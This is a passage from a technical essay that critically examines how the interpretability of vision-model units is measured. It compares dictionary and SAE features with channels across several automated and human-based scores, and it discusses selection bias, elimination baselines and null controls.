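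An appendix also tests an SAE with an L1 penalty, trained with various dictionary sizes and penalty constants. Its features scored higher than the channels but lower than the K-means directions. The best SAE had a mean index of −0.0188, compared with −0.0159 for K-means. The paper plots the channels' scores but doesn't state their mean. The index has arbitrary units, so we can rank the three methods but can't tell whether a person would notice the differences.

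The SAE may also have been weaker than it could have been. Klindt and colleagues trained it on 50,000 vectors, one per training image, for 200 passes, or 10 million presentations. Gorton trained each InceptionV1 SAE on 5 billion vectors taken from individual positions. Averaging over positions mixes everything in the image into one vector, which makes it harder for an SAE to separate patterns that occur in different places.

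Klindt and colleagues also had the program do the forced-choice task with references and queries from progressively less extreme activations, down to the middle tenth. Accuracy fell for both channels and directions, but it was higher for directions at every difficulty. This is better evidence than results from only the five top images, which can miss other patterns a unit responds to.

The directions' lead was largest when the program matched images by color, smaller with LPIPS and smallest with class labels. LPIPS also seems to depend heavily on color. When Klindt and colleagues arranged the exemplars on a map by their LPIPS similarity, color was a major factor in the layout and category a lesser one. Much of what the index measures in this layer may therefore be color similarity. A direction for greenish pictures is easy to understand, but finding one is less of an achievement than separating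 cats from cars in InceptionV1's channel 55.

Even very simple combinations sometimes beat channels. Klindt and colleagues added the standardized activations of every pair of channels and compared the index of the sum with that of the better channel in the pair:

Synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

Most pairs had negative synergy, but a good fraction had positive synergy. The more interpretable a channel was, the less it could gain from its best partner. We would expect this if some patterns are spread over two channels while others have their own channel. But with 32,640 pairs among 256 channels, some sums will have unusually similar exemplars by chance. The two pairs the paper illustrates have the highest synergy.

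### The Machine Interpretability Score

A year later, Zimmermann and Brendel, who had worked on the human experiments, joined Klindt to build a better substitute for participants. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, they kept the forced-choice task but replaced LPIPS with DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned to match human judgments of image pairs.

Their Machine Interpretability Score takes the weakly activating references into account as well. For each query q, it calculates how much more the query resembles the strongly activating references E⁺ than the weakly activating ones E⁻:

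Δ(q) = mean similarity to E⁺ − mean similarity to E⁻

If q⁺ is the correct query and q⁻ the other one, the predicted probability of a correct choice is

p = σ((Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)) / α)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score is the average of p over 20 trials with different images. For example, if Δ is 0.3 for the correct query and −0.1 for the other, then with α = 0.16 the probability is σ(2.5), or about 92%. (The paper prints α as a multiplier, but then no score could exceed about 0.65, and it reports scores of 0.99.) The constant α is the only number the researchers fitted to human data, using 5% of the units that people had judged.

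The score predicts human accuracy very well. In the human study of nine networks, its correlation with people's average accuracy was 0.98 across conditions and 0.80 across individual units. Even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82 for individual units, because only about 30 people judged each one, which makes their measured accuracy uncertain.

The researchers also tested the score's predictions on new channels. They scored all the channels of InceptionV1 and ResNet50 that people had not yet judged, and chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring in each network. The high-scoring channels averaged 0.99, and the low-scoring ones averaged 0.63 in InceptionV1 and 0.59 in ResNet50. The 236 people they then recruited for the task did best on the high-scoring channels, worse on randomly chosen ones and worst on the low-scoring ones, and their accuracy was close to the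 predictions.

The score was reliable enough for Zimmermann and colleagues to examine more than 70 million units in 835 networks. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives the details. The average score per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 scored highest. This leaves little room for a dictionary to improve on InceptionV1's channels, at least on the easy version of the task, which uses extreme images.

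Units in wider layers tended to score higher, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, but width may be correlated with other properties, such as depth. Scores fell over the first fifth of a network's depth, rose steadily after that, and dropped again in the last tenth.

All of these results concern channels and neurons. The earlier version mentions that the score could also be used on arbitrary directions in activation space, and the formula allows this. But no published study appears to have calculated it for NMF directions or SAE features, so the best-validated automated score for convolutional networks offers no evidence on whether dictionary features are more interpretable than channels.

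### The Monosemanticity Score

Several later studies of SAEs on vision models use the Monosemanticity Score, which Pach and colleagues (2025) tested on CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and the version they used is a vision transformer, so their results are not direct evidence about convolutional networks.

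The score includes every image in a dataset, not just the strongest exemplars. Let aₙ be a unit's activation on image n, rescaled so that the lowest activation is 0 and the highest is 1. Let sₙₘ be the similarity of images n and m according to a separate network, the image encoder. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit:

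MS = Σₙ≠ₘ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σₙ≠ₘ aₙ aₘ

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of by the total weight. With that formula, a feature active on only a few images would score close to zero, however similar those images were. The paper's scores near 1 therefore suggest that the researchers calculated the weighted average.

Pach and colleagues compared the score with the judgments of 71 people. In each of 1,000 questions, participants saw the 16 top images for each of two units and chose the set whose images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time, averaged over differences in score from 0 to 0.9. Agreement rose from 56% for pairs with nearly equal scores to 94% for those with the largest differences. The score therefore tracks how similar a unit's top images look to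 people, but participants did not have to predict a unit's response to a new image, as participants in the forced-choice task did.

SAE features scored far higher than CLIP's own neurons. The table gives the highest score of any unit in the last layer, for two kinds of SAE. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch of images, and Matryoshka also trains each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own.

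| Units | Same width as the layer | 4 times as wide | 16 times | 64 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP neurons | 0.01 | – | – | – |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Comparing the highest scores favors large dictionaries, which have more chances to produce an exceptional feature. But even in a Matryoshka SAE as wide as the layer, about 90% of the features scored higher than the neurons. Scores rose overall as the dictionary widened to four times the layer's width, then fell as it widened further.

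The best neuron scores only 0.01, partly because neurons are active on many more images than features are. Suppose two photographs of snouts, with a similarity of 0.8, fully activate a feature, and the other 998 photographs in the dataset don't activate it at all. The feature scores 0.8. A neuron might respond just as strongly to the same two photographs but be half active on all the others, which have an average similarity of 0.05. Almost all the weight then falls on pairs of unrelated photographs, so the neuron scores about 0.05. A person who saw only the two photographs that most activate each one could not tell the feature from the neuron.

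The neuron responds to many unrelated things, which could justify its low score, but in CLIP this broad activity may mean very little. The neurons in these layers can be positive or negative, so after rescaling, an image with an activation of zero can get a weight of around a half. Convolutional channels after a ReLU have a minimum of zero, so the difference between their scores and those of SAE features might be much smaller.

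The score also changes with the image encoder. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) scored the same SAEs with three encoders. Scores were consistently highest with CLIP, followed by BLIP2, another network for images and text, and lowest with DINOv3, a network trained without labels. The reason seems to be that some encoders represent all images fairly similarly. The average similarity of two images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3.

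This makes it unsafe to compare Monosemanticity Scores from studies that use different encoders. The comparison between CLIP's neurons and SAE features is less affected, because Pach and colleagues scored both with DINOv2 in their main results.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no encoder. They describe each image by the set of SAE features that are active on it, and count two images as similar if these sets overlap:

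similarity = number of features active on both / number active on at least one

A feature's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it. For the SAEs trained on DINOv3, this score and the Monosemanticity Score mostly ranked features alike, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 setups. That version of DINOv3 is a convolutional network, ConvNeXt, so these are among the few automated scores for SAE features in a convolutional network, although the network was not trained as a classifier. Filus and Pokuciński did not set out to compare the features with channels, and their score would be awkward to use for that because the dictionary itself determines which images count as similar. Replacing its features with channels would also change how similarity is measured.

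### Explain-and-simulate scoring

The images that activate a feature can be similar without anyone being able to say what the feature responds to. In 2023, Bills and colleagues developed an alternative test for language models, which measures how well a unit's activations can be predicted from a verbal description of it. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted this test to SAEs for three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard ViT.

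1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a model write a caption for every square.
2. Take five images that strongly activate the feature, and give a language model the captions together with the feature's activation in each square. Ask it what the feature responds to.
3. Give a language model this explanation and the captions of ten other images, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in every square.
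4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the feature's score.

The average score per SAE ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In one setup, shuffling the captions lowered the average from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carry information about what the features respond to.

In a small check against people, participants explained two features, one for branches and one for water, and then predicted the features' activations. Over 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The language model did better than the participants on average, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Two features that people can easily name are a weak basis for judging the method on thousands of others.

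Chiaburu and colleagues then compared this score with the Monosemanticity Score and with standard measures of reconstruction, sparsity and the geometry of the dictionary, across 27 combinations of network, dataset and type of SAE. Most measures had at most moderate correlations with one another, and none had a strong correlation with the explain-and-simulate score. The results for DINOv2 on a subset of ImageNet show how badly two scores for interpretability can disagree:

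| SAE | Features active | Monosemanticity Score | Explain-and-simulate score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 penalty | 50% | 0.0059 | 0.28 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.0026 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.0010 | 0.43 |

Matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time to explain what the previous ones did not, ranks worst on one score and best on the other.

The disagreement may be partly due to how the study calculated the Monosemanticity Score. In all nine combinations of network and dataset, the SAE with the most active features had the highest score and the one with the fewest had the lowest. Pach and colleagues instead found that stricter sparsity gave higher scores. Dividing by the number of pairs, as in their printed formula, would produce this reversal, because rarely active features would then score close to zero. Chiaburu and colleagues attribute their low scores to training on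 patches instead of whole images, which could also contribute.

The correlations are also between averages over whole SAEs, so two scores might still agree on which features within one SAE are clearest. Even so, a higher average on one of these scores is not enough to call an SAE more interpretable.

Explain-and-simulate scoring would probably undervalue many units in convolutional networks, both channels and features. A caption for one square of a photograph is unlikely to mention the orientation of a curve, so the language model would have little chance of identifying one of Gorton's curve detectors. Chiaburu and colleagues also include no single neurons for comparison in their main experiments.

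### Scoring against annotated concepts

Another way to avoid relying on similar images is to compare features with existing human labels for photographs, as Network Dissection did for channels. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2, which are also transformers. It uses bird photographs labeled for 312 attributes, such as wing color, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labeled objects.

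They count a feature as present in an image if its activation is above zero, and compare this with the label using the F₁ score:

F₁ = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of images with both the feature and the attribute, FP the number with only the feature, and FN the number with only the attribute. The score is 1 when the feature and the attribute occur in exactly the same images.

An SAE sometimes splits one attribute among several features. For example, it might have one feature for striped bellies of one color and another for striped bellies of a different color. Klotz and colleagues therefore let up to three features together represent an attribute, which consistently gave better matches than the best single feature. They also subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a good match by chance. The remaining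 scores were well below those of classifiers trained to detect each attribute from the same activations, so the SAEs recovered only part of the available information.

A feature can match a label for the wrong reason, for instance if it responds to the water around ducks instead of their bills. To detect this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a photograph while keeping the rest the same, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one. The features matched to the new attribute should switch on, and those matched to the old one should switch off:

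score = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

For COCO, the edits only removed objects. As TopK dictionaries for the bird photographs grew, their features matched the labels better but soon responded less reliably to the edits. Some of the extra matches therefore probably came from things that merely occur together with the attributes. Dictionaries of moderate size best balanced matching the labels and responding to the edits.

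The same study tested whether other scores differ between a trained SAE and an untrained one or random activations. Label matches and responses to edits were both clearly lower without training, but the average Monosemanticity Score changed little. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that Pach and colleagues designed this score for single features, not whole SAEs. The result is still a reason not to treat a high average as evidence that training found meaningful features.

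Like Network Dissection, this method misses features that have no label in the dataset. Its rule for when a feature is present also suits SAEs better than channels, because an SAE feature is zero for most images, while a channel averaged over all positions is above zero if its pattern appears faintly anywhere. A fair comparison would need a separate threshold for each channel. The main experiments don't include channels or single neurons.

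### When the dictionary and the score reward the same thing

K-means groups images whose activation vectors are close, and the Interpretability Index is high if a unit's exemplars are close as measured with AlexNet. These criteria are related. If five images lie within a distance r of a cluster's center, no two of them can be more than 2r apart, whereas a channel's exemplars only have to share a high value in that channel and can differ in the other 255. If images that are close in ResNet50 are generally also close in AlexNet, K-means will tend to score higher than the channels, even if its clusters don't correspond to anything the network represents separately.

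We should expect such agreement in early layers, which respond to colors and edges in almost any image classifier. This would explain why the lead was largest for color, and why Klindt and colleagues found a similar lead in a network before training. The strength of the effect depends on how one picks a cluster's exemplars. The paper's main text defines a direction's activity as a dot product, which lets the images differ more. Several analyses in its appendix instead use the distance from the center.

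In one of these analyses, Klindt and colleagues moved step by step from the center of one cluster to the center of another and found that the index dropped sharply in between. This drop may not support the clusters, because there are probably fewer images between clusters than near their centers, so the closest five will be further apart. A better comparison would start from a random image and take its nearest neighbors in the layer. If such groups scored as well as the clusters, the index would show only that neighboring images look alike.

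Similarity scores can even be higher for the less monosemantic of two units. K-means assigns each image to one cluster, so photographs of dogs in front of trees might form their own cluster. Its exemplars would all look alike even though it combines two patterns. An SAE might represent the same photographs with one feature for snouts and another for tree bark. The snout feature's exemplars would then have all sorts of backgrounds, which would lower its score. The higher index score for K-means is therefore poor evidence that its directions are more monosemantic than the SAE's.

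The agreement still shows that images a dictionary groups together in one network also score as similar under another network, so the groups are not just a peculiarity of the layer. To conclude that people would understand the directions better, we would need to know that the score is as accurate for directions as for channels. The Machine Interpretability Score has been shown to be accurate only for channels, which come from a network trained to classify images, not to group similar ones. Dictionary features might raise the score more than they help people. One could check this by calculating the score for the channels and NMF directions that participants judged in the experiments of Colin and colleagues, and seeing whether it shows the same gap that was found with people.

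Edited photographs avoid the circularity. Two versions of a photograph, one showing a bird with a plain breast and the other showing the same bird with a spotted breast, are nearly identical by most measures of similarity, so similarity cannot explain why a feature responds to only one of them. Researchers could run the same test on the channels and dictionary features of a convolutional network, but no published study appears to have done so.

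## How much of the advantage comes from selection and presentation?

In the main human experiments on convolutional networks, people were right 4 to 9 percentage points more often with NMF directions than with channels. Colin and colleagues chose each direction from ten candidates, and that alone could produce a gap of about that size. Nobody has measured whether it did. The choice of images also affects the result, but it could have reduced the measured advantage as easily as increased it.

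### One direction out of ten

Colin and colleagues kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. They chose by frequency because a random choice might pick noise and a choice by importance would favor directions over channels. They call this method "principled and symmetric".

Their objection to a random choice is reasonable, but a rule can avoid noise without always picking the most common direction. For example, it could pick each direction with a probability equal to the share of photographs in which that direction is the strongest. If a channel's 300 photographs contain 200 snouts and 100 grilles, this rule picks the snout direction two thirds of the time, the grille direction one third of the time, and the spare directions never. Colin and colleagues' rule always picks the snout direction.

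The claim that the rule is symmetric is harder to accept, because the channels were not selected with it. Researchers could apply a similar rule to channels by taking ten that respond to the same 300 photographs, putting them on a common scale, and keeping the one that is most often the strongest. Choosing by frequency also did not fully avoid the bias toward important directions. In VGG16, but not in ResNet50, the chosen directions were slightly more important to the class score than their channels (p = 0.001).

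The rule inflates the advantage only if frequent directions are easier to recognize than rare ones. One reason to expect this is that the trials draw the nine strongly activating references at random from a direction's top 150 photographs. If only 40 of the available photographs contain a direction's pattern, at most 40 of the 150 can show it, so on average only about two of the nine references will. A direction whose pattern appears in 500 photographs doesn't have this problem.

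But frequent directions could also be harder to recognize. NMF does not subtract the average activation vector before finding directions, so the most frequent direction may capture something generic that most of the 300 photographs share. People might recognize a rarer, more specific direction more easily.

### How much selection could add

We can estimate the effect of selection with a standard formula:

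gain ≈ ρ × E(n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of accuracy across directions, ρ is the correlation between a direction's accuracy and the selection criterion, and E(n) is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 10, E(n) is 1.54. If σ is 12 points and ρ is 0.25, keeping the direction that ranks highest of ten on the criterion adds about 0.25 × 1.54 × 12 = 4.6 points of accuracy, compared with keeping one at random.

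This is almost exactly the 4.7-point gap in the first ResNet50 experiment. With these numbers, a randomly chosen direction would be about as easy to recognize as a channel. The numbers are assumptions, so the calculation shows only what could have happened.

A pilot for *Capability ≠ Interpretability* provides some evidence on σ. The researchers scored 80 units of a vision transformer and then simulated smaller samples. The averages of ten-unit samples had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 9 or 10 points for single units. Forced-choice accuracy for NMF directions in a convolutional network may vary more or less than that, but σ could plausibly be 12 points.

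We know much less about ρ. The effective number of candidates is also uncertain, because if only three of the ten directions represent real patterns, the choice is really among three. With σ fixed at 12 points, the gain is:

| Correlation ρ | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.50 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 9.2 |

Even with ten real candidates, selection could explain the whole 8.9-point gap in the experiment with matched categories only if ρ were nearly 0.5. Selection therefore more plausibly explains part of the advantage than all of it.

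An earlier result suggests that selection sometimes matters little. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people did only slightly better on hand-picked channels of InceptionV1 than on random ones (p = 0.59 with photographs as references). This is weak evidence about NMF directions, because the selection criterion was different and participants were right 92% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

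Selection could also explain why the advantage grows with depth. If directions in deep layers vary more in how recognizable they are, σ is larger there and the same selection rule adds more to the advantage. Researchers could settle this by running the same trials on the other nine directions for each channel, or at least on the second most frequent one.

### Photographs sorted by the channel

Colin and colleagues also drew the photographs illustrating each direction only from the 2,900 that activated its channel most strongly (2,500) or most weakly (400). This can remove photographs that would have confused people about the direction, but it doesn't affect the channel, whose top 150 and bottom 20 photographs are the same in the smaller set.

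Suppose we fit NMF only to the snouts and grilles that most strongly activate the first channel of our two-channel layer, and it finds one direction for snouts and one for grilles. The dictionary has no direction for bark. A photograph of bark at strength 2 has the activation vector (0, 2), and the dictionary's closest approximation to it is a grille at strength 1.2. In a search of the whole dataset for the grille direction, this photograph would rank above an ordinary grille at strength 1. But bark does not activate the first channel, so the photograph is not among that channel's 2,500 strongest. Participants would see only grilles and wrongly conclude that the direction responds to nothing else.

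The restriction could also make some trials harder. The weakly activating images for the snout direction come from the same 2,900 photographs, and some of them might show grilles, which activate the channel but not the direction. Grilles are more similar to snouts, at least in the network's activations, than photographs from the bottom of the whole dataset would be.

A dictionary fitted to a whole layer would not need this restriction, because it would also have to represent bark. Colin and colleagues recommend testing such dictionaries in future work.

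### Chosen examples and excluded features

The published examples of SAE features were selected more strongly than this. Gorton chose features of InceptionV1 that looked interpretable. Bricken and colleagues, who studied a small language model, say they cherry-picked their four detailed case studies of features for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of encoding data as text). They needed features for contexts that a simple program could recognize, and most features don't have such a context. These examples can show that clear features exist. To find out how clear a typical feature is, Bricken and colleagues rated a separate sample.

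Even a random sample depends on which features are eligible. Of the 4,096 features in their main dictionary, Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 that were never active and another 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million tokens (pieces of text). In their experience, almost none of the second group are interpretable, and they suspect these features are artifacts of SAE training.

It makes sense to drop features that are never active, because they have no exemplars to look at. Dropping the very rare ones is more questionable if the aim is to judge the dictionary as a whole, but the effect is small. If 80% of the remaining features were interpretable and none of the very rare ones were, including the rare ones would lower the interpretable share to 74%.

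*Capability ≠ Interpretability* removed features at the other extreme, those active on more than 10% of image patches. This affected only about 7 to 90 candidate features per network, out of dictionaries of 3,840 or 7,680. But a feature active on a tenth of all patches takes part in far more reconstructions than a rare one, so these exclusions leave out a disproportionate share of the network's activity.

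Their choice among the remaining features matters more. They took one photograph for each of 559 broad classes and selected the three features that contributed most to the network's prediction for it. Because some features came up repeatedly, the study covered between 545 and 1,305 features per network, or about 7% to 26% of each dictionary. This is a good sample for testing whether people understand what drives the network's predictions, but not whether they would understand a typical feature. Comparing features sampled by importance with channels sampled at random would mix the two questions.

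SAEs also learn partly different features each time they are trained, so one could argue for counting only those that reappear. The same researchers trained a second SAE for each network and found a reasonably close match for 50% to 84% of the features. Counting only these features changed the median score by at most 3.3 points, raising it in two networks and lowering it in four, so in this study the restriction would not have made SAEs look consistently better.

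### When top exemplars mislead

Even with a fair sample of units, a unit's strongest exemplars can suggest a pattern that doesn't describe it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, when they looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, they were about historical events with dates, and in novels, they were about people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Anyone who had used only one collection would have described the neuron confidently but incompletely.

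To see how common this was, they gave two annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were the strongest for some unit or a random selection:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% |

Across the four collections they used, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

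Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the illusion has two main causes besides annotator mistakes. The model gives similar sentences similar activation vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be close to one another and have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region of activation space, so the furthest sentences in one collection are about something different from the furthest in another.

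The first cause may also explain why random directions in AlexNet looked meaningful to Szegedy and colleagues. The second cause is harder to rule out for images. Colin and colleagues took all their photographs from ImageNet, including the new ones participants had to judge. A direction might respond to dog snouts in ImageNet and to something else in medical scans or street scenes, and participants would still pass the test. Gorton's InceptionV1 exemplars also come only from ImageNet.

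The forced-choice task protects against one part of the illusion. The annotators could count any shared property as a pattern, but participants in the forced-choice task must use the property to pick out a new image. An incidental property, such as a similar background in several of the nine references, often won't help them choose correctly.

### Sampling the whole range of activation

A stricter method includes images that activate the unit weakly or moderately. Bricken and colleagues did this when they rated 162 features and neurons from a language model, because they thought their earlier work had relied too much on the strongest examples. They divided the range between zero and each unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from them. The rater scored 412 intervals without knowing whether each came from a feature or a neuron.

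The rater formed a hypothesis about the unit and then scored the unit out of 14, with up to 3 points for confidence in the hypothesis, 5 for how well the activations fit it, 3 for how well the unit's effect on the model's predictions fit it, and 3 for how specific it was. The median for features was 12. The median for neurons was 0, the score given when the rater couldn't come up with a hypothesis. Selection of the kind discussed above is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

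However, the rater had helped develop the method, and the blinding may have been imperfect, because someone who has looked at many SAE features might recognize one from how it responds. The rubric also gave points for effects on the model's output, which the image experiments did not show to participants.

The strong intervals fit the hypotheses better than the weak ones. For example, Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is strongly active, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active. Only 0.13% of all text is in Arabic script, so the feature is informative even at its weakest. But someone who saw only the strongest examples would overestimate how reliably it indicates Arabic.

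*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post about a later study of a large language model, raises a related objection to naming features after their strongest examples. It argues that most activations of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature have nothing to do with the bridge. Equal intervals only partly address this, because weak activations are usually far more common than strong ones. A feature can look good in 10 of 11 intervals while most of its activations fall in the remaining one.

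For convolutional networks, the closest human test is the harder version of the forced-choice task, in which Zimmermann and colleagues took the new images from lower percentiles of a channel's activation and accuracy fell sharply. No published experiment appears to have repeated this with dictionary features, and copying the procedure exactly would bias the comparison against them. An SAE feature may be active on only 0.5% of photographs, in which case its activation at the 99th percentile is zero and the supposedly stronger image wouldn't contain the pattern. Sampling images from activation intervals between zero and the maximum, like those in Gorton's figures, avoids this problem.

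It isn't clear whether a test that uses only the strongest images favors channels or directions. If a channel's strongest images are all snouts but its weaker ones include grilles, adding the weaker images would lower its score and increase the advantage of a clean snout direction. But the direction could also have problems at low activations, as the Arabic feature does. The language model results suggest that features keep a large lead when we include weaker activations, but we don't know whether NMF directions in ResNet50 would.

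The number and type of reference images also matter a great deal. Borowski and colleagues found that people were right 73% of the time when shown one strongly activating photograph, and 91% of the time when shown nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating ones. This 18-point difference came from presentation alone and is several times the gap between directions and channels in ResNet50. Colin and colleagues used the same layout for directions and channels, so presentation can't directly explain their result, but a gap measured under one layout may not hold under another.

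### The missing baseline

The forced-choice task also lets people succeed by elimination, as in the trial with the monkey. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), four of the six researchers who had compared channels with NMF directions measured how often this works. In trials from the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking (position 25,000 out of 50,000) and kept the weakly activating references. Someone who relied only on the strongly activating images should then have been right half the time.

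The 62 people tested on ResNet50 were right 60.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%), and the 46 tested on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, were right 53.6% of the time (51.3% to 55.9%). The extra ten points for ResNet50 probably come mostly from the weakly activating references, since participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues were close to chance without references.

The baseline is high enough to change a ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues had measured about 83% for ResNet50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, so the transformer now ranks higher.

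The same could happen when we compare directions with channels, because nobody has measured the baseline for directions. It might be higher than for channels if directions separate categories more cleanly, which would make elimination easier. It might also be lower, since many photographs may not activate a direction at all, and the direction's weakest images could then be a mixed collection that provides few clues.

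The earlier estimate of how often people recognized the pattern assumed a baseline of 50%. For an accuracy a and any baseline b, the share of trials is (a − b)/(1 − b). The table uses the first ResNet50 experiment and assumes that the baseline for its channels is 60%, which gives a share of 47% for channels:

| Assumed baseline for directions | Share recognized | Difference from channels |
| --- | --- | --- |
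| 50% | 67% | +20 points |
| 55% | 63% | +16 |
| 60% | 59% | +12 |
| 65% | 53% | +6 |
| 70% | 45% | −2 |

The advantage would disappear if the features' baseline were about 69%, nine points above the channels' baseline. That difference is bigger than the one between ResNet50 and ViT-B/32, so a complete reversal seems unlikely. But the advantage could easily be half or one and a half times the size we would calculate by assuming equal baselines. Matching the categories of the strongly and weakly activating images should have brought the baselines down, but Colin and colleagues didn't measure them in that experiment either.

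The correction has weaknesses. Photographs from the middle of the ranking may still contain a little information. People may also rely less on elimination when the other references are useful, and subtracting the full baseline would then correct too much.

### Pointing and naming

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* addresses this problem by replacing the forced choice with pointing and naming tasks, which have no wrong image to eliminate.

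The pointing score compares the clicked pixel with the rest of the photograph. If p is the share of pixels with lower activation than the clicked one, and m is the corresponding share for the photograph's average activation, the score is

50 × p/m if p is below m, and otherwise 50 + 50 × (p − m)/(1 − m)

Suppose only 20% of the pixels are above the average activation, so m = 0.8. A click on a pixel with a higher activation than 90% of the others (p = 0.9) then scores 75. Random clicks would average only 35 in this example, although the score is meant to put features with small and large active areas on a common scale, with chance at 50. The average is lower because 50 is the score for a click at average activation, and most pixels here are below that.

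However, people tend to click on the main object rather than at random, and the researchers had chosen features that were important for classifying photographs. A participant who ignored the explanation and clicked on the most prominent object might therefore do quite well. The study does not appear to have repeated its control for the pointing task, using uninformative explanations, so that task is missing a baseline too.

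In the naming task, the researchers scored each description in two ways. Plausibility is the similarity, measured with CLIP, between the description and small crops around the most active spot in each of the nine photographs. Agreement is the similarity, measured with a language model, between different people's descriptions of the same feature. Median plausibility ranged from 0.253 to 0.274 across the six networks, compared with 0.19 for descriptions paired with the wrong feature, so people's descriptions carried some information about the features. A plausible description could still be wrong, since "dog" fits crops of dogs whether the feature responds to dogs or to fur.

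Participants also rated their confidence in each description from 1 to 5, but these ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. DINOv2 had the highest confidence rating, 3.68, and the lowest pointing score, 71. The larger of the two networks trained on labeled images had a confidence rating of 3.61 and a pointing score of 86. SigLIP's pointing score was only 0.4 points above DINOv2's, and it fell below DINOv2's when the researchers used a different method to make the heatmaps. With either method, though, DINOv2's features were among the hardest to locate.

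Confidence sometimes rises with accuracy. Borowski and colleagues found that people were both more confident and more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images. Confidence may be more useful for comparing ways of presenting the same unit than for comparing different sets of units, such as channels and dictionary features.

### A fairer comparison

An experiment using existing methods could remove most of these uncertainties. Researchers would train one dictionary on a whole layer of ResNet50 or InceptionV1, then sample features and channels at random, using the same rule to exclude units that are almost never active. They could also draw a second sample of each, chosen by importance to the network's predictions, to see whether dictionaries help mainly with the most important units.

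Exemplars for every unit would come from a search of the same full set of photographs. The new images would come from several activation intervals between zero and the unit's maximum, and some would come from a second collection of photographs. A separate group of participants would see uninformative references for the same units, giving separate baselines for features and channels. The pointing task would also need such a group.

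Testing more units should take priority over collecting more answers per unit. In the pilot for *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, adding units stabilized the average more than repeating trials on the same units did. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points across units, comparing 80 features with 80 channels would give a standard error of about 1.9 points for the difference, even if we knew each unit's accuracy exactly. With 300 of each, the standard error would be about 1 point, which is small enough to detect a gap of 4 or 5 points with confidence.

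Zimmermann and colleagues estimated a cost of about $25,000 for 200,000 responses, or roughly 12 cents each. At that rate, 30 responses for each of 600 units would cost a little over $2,000, and adding a control group of the same size would double that.

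## Do untrained networks and random dictionaries give the same advantage?

Klindt and colleagues found that directions identified by an algorithm can score higher for interpretability than channels even in an untrained ResNet50. Experiments on language models give related results for SAEs. A lead over channels is therefore weak evidence about what a network learned, though the features can still be meaningful.

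### The logic of a null control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research needs similar tests, in which researchers apply a method to a system they know lacks what they are looking for.

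For dictionaries, the quantity to test is the lead over channels:

G = mean score of features − mean score of channels

Suppose G, the features' lead over the channels, is 10 points in a trained network and 8 points in an untrained copy. Then only 2 points of the lead depend on training. A correction for multiple comparisons would not help, because the lead is real and only its source is in doubt.

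Researchers can train a dictionary on an untrained network to test whether the advantage of dictionary features over channels requires a trained network. They can also apply a random dictionary to a trained network to test whether the dictionary has to be learned.

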